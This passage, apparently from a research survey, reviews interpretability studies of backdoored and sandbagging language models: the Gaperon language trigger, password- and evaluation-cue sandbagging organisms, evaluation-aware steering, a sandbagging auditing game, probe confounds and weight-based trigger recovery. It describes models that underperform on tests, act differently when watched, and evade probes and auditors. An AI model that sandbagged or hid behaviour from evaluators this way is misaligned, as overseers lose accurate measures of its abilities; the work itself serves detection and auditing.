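Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, especially 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. Corrupting the last position in those layers stops the switch, so the signal must be there. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it travels in a part of activation space orthogonal to natural French, which means it would have no component along the French direction.

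They also tried to measure this directly. At each layer, they subtracted the English sentence's activations from the French sentence's in each of the 30 pairs, then averaged the differences to get a French direction. But the differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. Kulumba and colleagues concede that in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there is "no stable axis" for it to be orthogonal to.

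The probes cannot establish orthogonality either. A probe outputs "English" whenever the component along its direction is below a threshold, so that component could be small but nonzero. Near-orthogonality would show only that training had not aligned the signal with the French direction, because unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only 1/64, as in the earlier superposition example.

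The comparison with ordinary French text is also a problem. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English and only the next word should be French. A probe trained on French and English sentences might detect the language of the preceding text rather than the language of the next word. An English prompt that asks for a French translation would be a better comparison, but Kulumba and colleagues did not use one.

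In ordinary translation, a model can determine the output language in its middle layers, before it determines the meaning of the output word. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate a German word into Italian and another to translate a French word with a different meaning into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the German-Italian run into the French-Chinese run. When they copied it between layers 12 and 16, the model translated the French word into Italian. From layer 17 onwards, it gave the Italian translation of the German word instead. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) also finds that models use small groups of neurons to represent the intended language separately from meaning.

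Dumas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which predictions read from the middle layers looked English until the last few layers, whatever the output language. If Gaperon behaves similarly, its English-looking middle layers may have little to do with the backdoor. Even so, a monitor that used these probes to check the middle layers for French would have missed the trigger.

### Heads shared with ordinary French

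In an earlier study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the same five researchers (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the trigger uses some of the components the model normally uses for language. To find the attention heads that respond to the trigger, they compared prompts containing the real Latin words with prompts containing fake Latin triggers of the same length. They also compared French prompts with English ones to find the heads that respond to ordinary French. In both cases, they patched in each head's average output and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the first token of a French continuation.

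They then took the top ten heads from each list and calculated the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either:

overlap = shared heads / (20 − shared heads)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap was 0.33 for French (five of the ten heads were the same) and 0.43 for German (six of the ten). Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The heads with the clearest overlap for French were in layers 27 and 30.

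For one of these, in layer 27, Lasnier and colleagues compared its average output on triggered prompts with its output on ordinary French. The cosine similarity was 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so by this point the triggered computation has something in common with ordinary French. The similarity is probably not just a general feature of that layer, because the outputs for French and German were much less alike.

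The two studies agree that the trigger forms early. Lasnier and colleagues place this in about the first eighth of the 8-billion-parameter model and the first 4 to 7 layers of the 24-billion-parameter one. The studies also agree that the trigger ends up using components that the model uses for ordinary French, but they disagree about at what depth. Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal that stays hidden until the last MLP converts it. Apart from the unexplained effect at layer 17, they find nothing between layers 8 and 30 that helps process it. Lasnier and colleagues, however, find attention heads in layers 27 and 30 that raise the probability of French. This may be partly because Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers in this part of the network, so the effects of helpful and unhelpful heads in the same layer could have cancelled out. The studies also used different baselines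 and measures of French.

Shared heads are not necessarily essential. Removing them made the German continuations harder for the model to predict but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models can produce French in several ways because they trained on so much of it. They leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing circuits in the same way.

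### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller pieces of the mechanism. They compared English prompts ending in the French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", or its German counterpart with ordinary translation requests and a sample of the model's training text without triggers. The translation requests help rule out features that are active whenever the model is about to write French. The researchers used F1 to score how well each feature detects the trigger. F1 is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the other text.

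They also tested whether the features controlled the output. They ablated features on triggered prompts to see whether the French stopped, and added a feature's direction on clean prompts to see whether French appeared. The best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Activations | Best F1 | Clean prompts steered into French | Drop in French on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
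| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

The attention, MLP and residual-stream features all include near-perfect detectors of the trigger, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control over the output. An auditor who found one of the attention or MLP detectors might mistake it for the condition variable, yet ablating it would change almost nothing. In the most successful residual-stream run, ablating the selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. One feature alone accounted for a drop of 67 percentage points. After the ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, so the intervention restored the normal branch instead of breaking the model.

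In that run, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. It may therefore encode something like "a language trigger is present", with the choice of language represented elsewhere. In the smallest model, Antoun and colleagues found no features that detected both triggers well.

Features at the final layer behaved differently. The best French detector was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on a lot of other text, and adding it to clean prompts almost never produced French. Ablating the selected features slightly raised the rate of French, from 71% to 77%. A standard gradient-based method had ranked these features among the most influential. Antoun and colleagues interpret them as traces of a choice the model has already made.

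These results depend heavily on the autoencoder. With four times as many features at layer 15 and the other settings unchanged, the best steering result fell from 89% to 4%, but ablation still caused a 61-point drop. The headline figures are also the best of many runs, and their error margins do not account for that selection.

Steering is weaker evidence than ablation here, because any direction that makes the model write French will pass a steering test. Autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained on text without triggers still produced one feature that steered 91% of clean prompts into French and another that steered 93% into German. Autoencoders trained on text with triggers hardly ever produced a feature that could steer the larger model into German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data, but the 93% result shows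 that one direction can be enough to steer into German.

### How the circuit meets the four criteria

An analyst can read the trigger's condition variable if they look for the trigger and not for French. The variable is only partly localised, because it occupies one position and a few features can suppress it, but many heads help to write it. The likely gate is an entire MLP layer, which Kulumba and colleagues did not break down into neurons.

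Ablating the residual-stream features gives good evidence that the variable is causal. It is much more precise than corrupting the whole position, which can make the model produce nonsense. A stricter test would check whether the model can still write French on request after the ablation. If it can't, the features may be part of its general ability to write French.

It is unclear whether the variable is two-valued. The outputs for triggered and clean prompts are far apart, but either a sharp switch or a graded variable that training pushed to two extremes could cause this. The reversed trigger, which works 70% of the time, might produce a weaker signal that crosses a threshold on some prompts. Changing the signal in small steps could show which it is. Antoun and colleagues tried four steering strengths, but their main results include only the best one.

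The condition is also looser than its developers intended. Gaperon responds to four of the other five orderings of the trigger's three words almost as readily as to the original, whereas an exact string match would reject all five. Even with all nine tokens in random order, it favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Describing the condition as "the text contains this exact phrase" would therefore be wrong for many inputs.

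One team did all three circuit studies, using one family of models. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger because their measurements were too noisy, so the full path from input to output is known for only one trigger in one model.

### What the researchers knew in advance

Knowing the trigger helped at every stage. Kulumba and colleagues used it to construct their clean and corrupt runs, and Lasnier and colleagues modelled their fake triggers on it. Antoun and colleagues used it to get the labels they needed to rank features, and they made triggers about 1% of the training text for their most successful autoencoders. They also knew from the earlier circuit study to look at the trigger's last token. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has none of these advantages, and Khilar calls naming the trigger "the hard problem".

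Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders without triggers. At layer 15, the ones with the good steering features lost most of the backdoor signal. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never did, even before any feature was ablated. At layer 26, other trigger-free autoencoders preserved the signal better, and ablating their features reduced the rate of triggered French from 75% to 39%. But the researchers still needed the trigger to choose those features and to measure the effect.

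## Locating the switch in models trained to fail tests

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studies a conditional much closer to test recognition than Gaperon's trigger, which switches between two harmless behaviours. Its models answer multiple-choice science questions correctly in one condition and wrongly in another. Tan, Le and Williams-King built 48 of these model organisms from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

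| Group | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | When told to answer correctly | When told to answer wrongly | 3 |
| Password | When a password precedes the question | When the question stands alone | 15 |
| Cue | When the question stands alone | When a notice announces an evaluation | 15 |
| Spread-out | When a password precedes the question | When the question stands alone | 15 |

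The spread-out models began as password models. Tan and colleagues then trained them further so that the switch was spread over many layers.

The cue models come closest to recognising a test. Tan and colleagues trained them on six wordings of the notice and tested them on a seventh, so these models must respond to something more general than one exact phrase. When a question has nothing before it, a cue model answers correctly and a password model answers incorrectly, so the question alone does not determine the branch.

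The wrong-answer branch can be very simple. When the notice was present, 10 of the 15 cue models gave the same letter for every test question and scored 22% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The password models scored between 0% and 4% without the password. A score that far below chance means they used some information about the right answer to avoid it.

### Written early, read later

To find the condition variable, Tan and colleagues ran each model on 40 questions in both conditions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the average in the wrong-answer ("locked") condition from the average in the honest condition and scaled the result to length 1:

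*v* = (honest average − locked average) / length of the difference

They call this the sandbagging axis. If *h* is the residual stream, the dot product *h*·*v* gives its position along the axis. Tan and colleagues reset this position while the model runs in the locked condition:

new *h* = *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*)*v*

Here *t* is the average position in the honest condition. If *t* is 10 and the current position is −4, the reset adds 14*v*. It leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged.

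Their causal model divides the residual stream into the position along *v* and everything else. Early layers detect the notice or the missing password and write a sandbagging value along *v*. A later layer combines that value with information about the question to determine the answer, which it writes into the rest of the residual stream. After that, the position along *v* no longer affects the output. In if-else terms, the position along *v* is the condition variable, and the step that determines the answer is the gate.

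The causal model predicts where a single reset should work:

layer of the last write ≤ layer of the reset ≤ layer of the first commit

If the experimenter resets the position too early, later layers can write the sandbagging value again, but if the reset comes too late, the model has already stored its wrong answer elsewhere. There may be many layers between these two points, only a few, or none.

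Tan and colleagues estimated both ends of the window without intervening. They took the layer that wrote most strongly along *v* as the last write. To estimate the first commit, they measured distances between activations, ignoring position along *v*, and compared pairs of questions the model answered with the same letter to pairs it answered with different letters. The two sets of distances are about equal before the model has formed an answer. Afterwards, the activations for same-letter pairs move closer together, and the estimated commit is where the distances change most from one layer to the next.

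In one Llama password model, accuracy was 89% with the password and 2% without it. The strongest write was at layer 15, and the estimated commit was near layer 22. Resetting the position at layer 15 alone raised accuracy without the password from 2% to about 90%. A single reset also worked at any other layer from 11 to 19. The predicted window, layers 15 to 22, was roughly right but began four layers too late and ended three layers too late.

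### How often one reset is enough

Tan and colleagues scored each reset by its recovery, the share of lost accuracy it restored. They chose the layer for each reset on 20 questions and tested the reset on 100 others. In 28 of the 33 prompted, password and cue models, a single reset at one layer achieved at least 70% recovery. The median recovery was 96%. With the same directions and layers, 25 of the 33 models also reached 70% on a second set of questions, OpenBookQA, where the median was 82%.

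The reset uses the same *t* for every question, so it cannot contain information about which answer is right. That information must come from the rest of the computation. According to *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering on multiple-choice questions may only push a model towards certain answer labels. But favouring one label would give about 25% accuracy here, so it cannot explain a recovery to around 90%.

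This is good evidence that the variable is causal, but Tan and colleagues reset models only from locked to honest, and a full test would also reset them from honest to locked. They also take the direction as given, so the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described remains possible, though less likely because the direction did not come from an optimiser.

The evidence for the window rule is weaker. Across the 33 models, the layer with the strongest write and the best layer for a reset had a correlation of 0.84. In the median model, the best reset layer was one layer after the strongest write, as the rule suggests. But in 13 of the 28 successful models, a reset worked at one or more layers after the estimated first commit. For example, one Mistral password model had an estimated commit at layer 19, but its only successful reset was at layer 30. Either the method of estimating the commit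 is unreliable or some models keep reading the variable after they start forming an answer.

Two of the five failures show how the condition and the answer can overlap. In a Qwen cue model, layers were still writing the sandbagging value after the estimated commit, and the best single reset recovered only 44%. Resetting five layers recovered 76%, and resetting every layer in the upper two thirds of the network recovered 95%. In a Mistral password model, the condition and the answer both built up gradually over about 15 layers, and even resetting every layer in the upper two thirds recovered only 16%.

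In 11 of the 33 models, resetting every layer in the band recovered less than resetting only the best layer. One Qwen password model fell from full recovery to 44%. An experimenter who reset only the whole band would have underestimated how much this variable controls.

### When the switch is spread over many layers

Resetting any single layer failed in all 15 spread-out models, with a median recovery of about 2%. Resetting all the layers in the band recovered at most 9%. With the password, 13 of the 15 models still scored above 80%, so the models had not lost the ability to answer.

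Tan and colleagues explain the failure with the same causal model. Many middle layers each write some of the condition and some of the wrong answer, so the answer begins to form before the condition is complete. In a companion study, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the same three researchers, Le, Tan and Williams-King, tried a more flexible edit on such a model. The edit reproduced the honest position along the direction almost exactly, but still recovered no more than 2%. An analyst could therefore read a condition from these activations, set it to the honest value and see no change in behaviour.

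Tan and colleagues found an intervention that completely restored the spread-out models. Attention heads at later positions read keys and values computed at earlier ones, including those of the password. They ran the model on the password once, stored its keys and values at every layer, and inserted them while the model answered questions without the password. They prove that this should give the same answers as typing the password before the question. The intervention therefore works however the network uses the password, but it doesn't locate the switch.

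### Test prompts and ordinary prompts

In *Routing Subspaces*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested a similar intervention on more kinds of behaviour. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to respond differently to prompts framed as tests than to prompts framed as ordinary use. For sandbagging, the model answers science questions less accurately when the prompt presents them as a capability test. For sycophancy, it agrees with a user's stated preference in ordinary use. For refusal, it refuses sensitive requests that look like an auditor's and complies with casual ones.

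For each behaviour, they measured the gap between the two framings:

gap = rate in ordinary use − rate on tests

The rate is accuracy for sandbagging, agreement for sycophancy and compliance for refusal. They then fitted a direction *d* to the difference between the two framings, in four middle layers chosen beforehand, and changed the activations on new prompts:

new *h* = *h* − λ(*h*·*d*)*d*

With λ = 1, this removes the component along *d*. With λ = 2, it reverses the component's sign. In the version submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, reversing the sign changed the gaps as follows, in percentage points:

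| Model | Sandbagging | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.8 → −0.8 | 49.6 → 30.8 | 32.1 → 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.0 → 14.5 | 69.2 → 67.9 | 61.1 → −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.8 → 27.3 | 70.8 → 22.1 | 79.6 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.8 → 6.8 | 62.5 → 62.5 | 53.9 → 26.4 |

The gap shrank by at least 12 points in 10 of the 12 cases, though the refusal figures come from only 28 questions. Both failures were for sycophancy. Konrad and colleagues suggest that one direction was not enough or that they chose the wrong layers. For Gemma 2 9B, moving slightly earlier in the network helped considerably, but for Llama no depth closed more than about a third of the gap. The test version of the sycophancy prompts also leaves out the user's preference, so a direction fitted to the difference between versions may partly encode whether the prompt states a preference.

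The most detailed results are for sandbagging in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the fitted direction from test prompts raised accuracy from 16.3% to 44.0%, close to the 44.7% on ordinary prompts, while removing a random direction of the same size left it at 16.0%. Konrad and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which Tan and colleagues did not. Pushing ordinary prompts along the fitted direction lowered accuracy to 16.3%, the same as on test prompts. General damage to the model would more probably have lowered accuracy to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, but Konrad and colleagues don't report the effect of a random push of the same strength.

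*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda, 2025) used a behaviour unrelated to wrong answers. Hua and colleagues' model writes type hints (optional notes about what kind of value a variable holds) in Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). The model also treats any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. When Hua and colleagues steered it to act as if deployed, it wrote fewer type hints.

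*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that this worked even when the prompt still contained a cue that the model was being evaluated. The same paper warns that a direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with one for refusal, so a change in safety behaviour after steering may not come from a change in test recognition. This is less of a problem for type hints because they have little to do with refusing requests. They also extend the evidence from single letters to code the model writes.

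### Which components write the direction

A successful reset identifies a direction and a layer, but not a full circuit. Le and colleagues call each such pair a "circuit" without identifying the heads and neurons that compute the direction.

Konrad and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of the trained model with those of the original model on the same prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the outputs of any one layer between 14 and 17 removed at most 35% of the effect of training on test accuracy, while replacing those of all four removed 94%. Replacing the outputs of the corresponding four layers removed all of the effect in Llama and 82% in Qwen, but replacing those of seven layers in Gemma 2 9B removed only 58%. The switch is thus partly localised to a group of layers that work together.

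The role of individual neurons is disputed. *Routing Subspaces* found that disabling selected MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B narrowed the sandbagging gap by at most 1.25 points. However, *How Language Models Learn to Deceive*, an earlier working paper by Konrad, describes neurons in the same model and in Qwen2.5 3B that activate when a particular letter is the right answer and lower that letter's score. In that account, attention heads first detect the test, and disabling three whole MLP layers raises test accuracy by 79 points.

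Neurons that lowered the score of B only if the prompt was a test and B was correct would come close to an if-else statement. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because one study disabled selected neurons and the other disabled whole layers. But disabling three layers does not show that the letter-specific neurons caused the change. Training in *Routing Subspaces* changed only the attention weights, which may have made attention more important in those models.

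In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer questions either correctly or wrongly, and measured which attention heads' outputs varied together across questions. Heads that formed a group when the models answered honestly had fewer strong correlations with each other when the models sandbagged. Disabling the heads that lost the most of these correlations recovered more accuracy than disabling random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. These heads may contain part of the gate, or they may only help to produce the wrong answers.

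### How sharp the switch is

Le and colleagues tested whether the variable behaves like a switch by moving it in small steps. In password models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position along the direction was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around a threshold near +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then levelled off. The step was clear but not instantaneous, since the rise from 10% to 90% of the full increase took 32% of the distance, or about 31 units.

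Because of this threshold, ablation can be misleading. Setting the position to 0 moves it only 29% of the way from locked to unlocked, and recovered an average of 34% of the lost accuracy. Setting it to the honest value recovered 98%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two interventions recovered 6% and 94%. An analyst who tried only the first on that model would probably have dismissed a direction that controls the behaviour. Le and colleagues think earlier attempts to unlock such models by steering failed for the same reason, since adding a fixed amount may not move the position past the threshold.

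Konrad and colleagues also found that, in Gemma 2 2B, removing half the component along their direction from test prompts had less than a fifth of the effect of removing all of it. Removing half narrowed the gap from 28.3 to 23.3 points, while removing all of it narrowed the gap to 0.7.

Scoring by letters can make a gradual mechanism look like a switch. The model's answer is whichever letter has the highest score, so a smooth rise in the right letter's score doesn't change the answer until that score overtakes the others. In one of Konrad and colleagues' checks, removing the direction changed accuracy only modestly but shifted the margins between letter scores substantially. Averaging across questions can make a switch look gradual, because different questions may have different thresholds. Plotting the scores for each question would help separate these effects from the gate itself.

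The inserted passwords test how precisely the model defines the condition. The correct password was DEPLOYMENT-7731 between two vertical bars. Tan and colleagues found that the stored activations of DEPLOYMENT-0000 or GALVANIZE-9137, also between bars, restored nearly all the lost accuracy, while those of the correct password without its bars restored 60% to 70%. Inserting only the first few tokens of the correct password restored some of the accuracy, and adding more tokens restored more.

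An ordinary password check would accept only the correct password. Tan and colleagues prove that inserting the activations of a wrong password is equivalent to typing that password, so these models would also accept it in a prompt. During training, each question appeared with either the correct password or nothing before it, so the models had no examples of a wrong password to reject. The condition they learned may be closer to "an unusual code precedes the question".

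A loosely defined condition can still control a sharp gate. An average across questions cannot show whether a partial password unlocks some questions completely or every question slightly, as was also the case with Gaperon's reversed trigger.

### What an auditor would need

All these interventions need examples already labelled by condition, such as honest and locked. Le and colleagues used only two examples of each condition to compute a direction that recovered 97% of the lost accuracy in two models. But an auditor who suspects a model of always sandbagging on tests may have no honest examples.

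The examples also have to show the same kind of sandbagging as the audited model, but their subject matters little. Le and colleagues fitted a direction on school science questions and used it to recover accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. In the four models they compared, however, the directions for prompted and password sandbagging were almost at right angles, and the prompted direction recovered about 0% in password models. They found no general sandbagging direction that an auditor could take from one kind of model and use on another.

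Single-letter scoring can also overstate success. Le and colleagues tested a publicly released model in which another team had spread the switch over many layers. Judged by the answer letter, their intervention seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%. They also trained a version of the cue model to write out its answers instead of giving one letter. In three of four training runs, no reset restored its ability while keeping its text fluent.

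Researchers deliberately trained the switch into each of these models, which may have made it unusually easy to find. Konrad and colleagues compared their direction with the one that separates test prompts from ordinary prompts in the model before sandbagging training. In Gemma 2 2B, the trained direction was roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, and the two directions were nearly at right angles in every case they tested. Training had therefore added something new rather than amplifying a distinction the model already made. Models trained for general use may have no single strong direction for recognising tests.

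Donnelly and colleagues tried to study a behaviour closer to ordinary test recognition. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The sign appeared on 91% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on none from HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. When the prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation, the sign appeared on 94% of the HarmBench questions. Without that statement, the model therefore seems to respond more to whether a question looks like an exam question than to whether it is part of an evaluation.

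Donnelly and colleagues labelled each answer by whether it contained the sign, but did not give these labels to the detection methods. They built ten linear probes and two other kinds of detector using the original model, then applied them to the trained model's activations from before the sign appeared. None reliably predicted which answers would contain the sign.

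## Searching without being told what is hidden

The researchers who studied the Gaperon trigger and the sandbagging switches knew the condition before they started. Someone auditing another developer's model knows neither the condition nor the behaviour, and the model may not contain a switch.

A blind search is harder, but it is closer to what a safety auditor has to do. An auditor who already knew the trigger could type it in and see what happened, without looking inside the network. A blind search must also distinguish sandbagging models from models that aren't sandbagging, because a method that flags both is of little use. Studies that examine only models with a planted switch cannot test whether a method does this.

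### An auditing game

In an auditing game, one team prepares models with hidden behaviours and another team tries to find them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic held. The first team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning that they scored below their ability on some tests unless the prompt met a particular condition. Cedar did so on many kinds of test, and Oak only on hacking challenges that involved tools. Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign, but Baobab and Maple had quirks that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

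The auditors received the weights, the test results and a smaller model that they knew to be honest. They had 160 person-hours to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging, then another 80 in a second phase, when they could also retrain the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every benign model.

| Model | Truth | Estimate, phase one | Estimate, phase two |
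|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates because the rules rewarded confidence, but this does not explain why the auditors suspected the wrong models.

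### Transcripts and prompts

In the first phase, the auditors relied mostly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They looked for implausible mistakes in transcripts and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's, because the other team had trained it to imitate a weaker model. But they found suspicious behaviour in Yew, a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. An automated transcript reader even flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test as possible evidence that the model was aiming for an inconspicuous result.

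The auditors also looked for prompts that would raise a model's score, on the theory that a sandbagging model can do better than it has shown. Cedar gained less from these prompts than Yew and the honest comparison model did. Some benign models improved even with apparently irrelevant prompts, and different prompts helped different models, so the auditors could not use the comparison model to judge what gain was normal. They correctly flagged Oak because of an 8-point gain on the hacking challenges, but they also flagged all three benign models.

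Asking a model directly is no more reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving asked ordinary models yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B gave false positives on 3 of 11 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B on 6. One of the 70B model's false positives was a claim that its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations.

### Probes and retraining

The auditors' probes did better than their transcripts and prompts. They trained the probes to distinguish a model's activations when told to play an honest character from its activations when told to play a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than the comparison model's across many tests. Analysis after the game confirmed that Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when the prompt unlocked its full ability, even after controlling for whether its answers were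 right.

But the probes also responded to double negatives, which raised the scores of Baobab, a benign model. The auditors noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. On Oak, the main probe did not respond when the auditors told the model to sandbag, so they rightly ignored it. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to favour them over the transcripts.

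Retraining was the most effective method. The auditors took one transcript of a stronger model solving a test question, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured how much its score rose on the whole test. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached when unlocked. The auditors ran out of time to retrain Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that retraining would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, although meeting the unlocking condition raises it by only 13.

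Retraining sometimes improved benign models as well. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it, and the honest comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Retraining therefore removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use retraining to remove sandbagging in the short term, since it can measure a model's ability more accurately whether or not the model was sandbagging. The retraining has to use the right test, however. Training Cedar on one test usually raised its scores on others, but training Oak on other tests left its hacking score almost unchanged.

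None of the ten methods in AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* traced a circuit. The closest was a sparse autoencoder analysis that Taylor and colleagues ran after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active in Cedar and Oak. But on the same tests, the most active feature in ordinary Llama 3.3 70B concerned refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who took such features as evidence of sandbagging might have accused that model too. The team remains divided on whether the analysis would have helped.

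They also tried adding random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the mechanism behind the sandbagging while leaving intact the ability it hides. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% of its starting value on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it was not. The difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026), a later study, got a clearer signal from the game's two sandbagging models. It added a small set of weights that make a model describe what it learned in training. With these weights, the two models more often claimed to be sandbagging than any non-sandbagging model did. They did not describe their specific behaviour, so an auditor would have learned that something was probably wrong, but not what condition triggered the sandbagging.

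### Detecting the model instead of the lie

A probe can score well by detecting which model wrote an answer rather than whether the answer is deceptive. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, presented at ICLR 2026) tested probes that read embeddings, which are vectors that represent a piece of text. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging answers when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model.

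The probes had learned to identify which model wrote an answer. Suppose most of the sandbagging answers in a dataset come from model A and most of the honest ones from model B. If A writes longer sentences, a probe can separate the two groups by sentence length and appear to detect sandbagging. The same probe would fail to separate honest from sandbagging answers if all of them came from A. Lin and colleagues confirmed this explanation by showing that the same kind of probe could separate one model's honest answers from another's, although neither set contained deception.

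These probes read the models' answers, so the result does not directly apply to probes that read activations. But activation probes have learned other shortcuts. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, the probability of the text, and style among the things that earlier deception probes responded to instead of deception. Baobab's double negatives exposed the negation shortcut.

The best control for a probe is to compare a model with itself, as Taylor and colleagues did when they compared Cedar's scores with and without the unlocking condition. This would rule out the identity confound. But the auditors could not have done this during the game, because the condition is what an auditor in a blind search is trying to find.

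Lin and colleagues also tested a method that needs no activations, asking the model the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that lacks an ability tends to make consistent mistakes, while a model that feigns incompetence has to choose how to fail, and its choices vary. The method caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It may not catch a model like Cedar, which was trained to make the mistakes of a weaker model.

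Lie detectors are also hard to judge on trained models. Cooney and colleagues argue that many model organisms do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has only learned to produce worse answers, there may be no internal lie for a probe to detect, and a low score would not show that the probe is bad. Anthropic also points out that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. For example, Oak could fail a hacking challenge by using its tools badly.

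*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that deny having a hidden goal. It scored its probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would give 50%. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of eight model organisms. On a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, it was only 63%, but rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The paper argues that, without the example, the model may not have represented itself as having the goal. If so, an auditor may have to provoke a behaviour before a probe can detect it.

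### Reading a trigger from the weights

Trigger recovery is a narrower problem, because the auditor is looking for an input rather than a lie. Khilar recovers triggers without running the audited model. The auditor needs that model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about six ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same base. The auditor has no examples of the trigger and no reason to think there is one.

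In Khilar's experiments, small models learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. With a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question, they agreed with the user instead. The method starts from the difference between each weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted model:

Δ*W* = suspect's *W* − trusted model's *W*

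For each token *k* in the vocabulary, it takes the vector *x*(*k*) that the token typically produces at that point in the base model, multiplies it by the difference, and measures the length of the result:

score(*k*) = average length of Δ*W* *x*(*k*) over the matrices at that point

A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. On its own, this is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to change the response to the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score among clean models:

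*z*(*k*) = (score(*k*) − clean average for *k*) / clean standard deviation for *k*

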